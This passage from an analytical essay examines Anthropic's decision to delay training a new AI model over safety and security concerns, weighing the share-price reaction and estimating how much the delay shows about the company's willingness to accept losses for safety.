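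Anthropic will also judge for itself when the delay should end. Amodei said it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This standard is less demanding than a rule that pretraining can't begin until the evaluators confirm particular improvements.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that they closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. This does not show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, because there were other reasons for the price to move. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. Rumours were also circulating that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses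 in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

The rise makes the delay look like less of a sacrifice, though Anthropic had to decide before it knew how investors would react. If companies come to expect a reward for announcing delays, they may delay more often, which would be good for safety. But each announcement would then be weaker evidence of what they would do when waiting was expensive.

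Suppose a reader thinks a company that would accept large losses for safety is twice as likely to delay like this as one that wouldn't. By the method used earlier for Anthropic's revision, the reader's confidence that Anthropic is the first kind of company would rise from 30% to 46%. That change is meaningful, but smaller than the rise to 77% in the earlier example of a company that holds back a finished model for months to meet its rules. The release pause could become that kind of evidence if it lasts, because those models are closer to earning money and Anthropic has named the safeguard it needs before releasing them.

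January will provide a better test. If Anthropic starts the run on schedule, that could mean the security work is finished, or that the company had always planned to start then. If the work is late and Anthropic extends the delay while a competitor releases a stronger model, it will be doing what it promised in its 2023 policy, even though its current policy does not require it.
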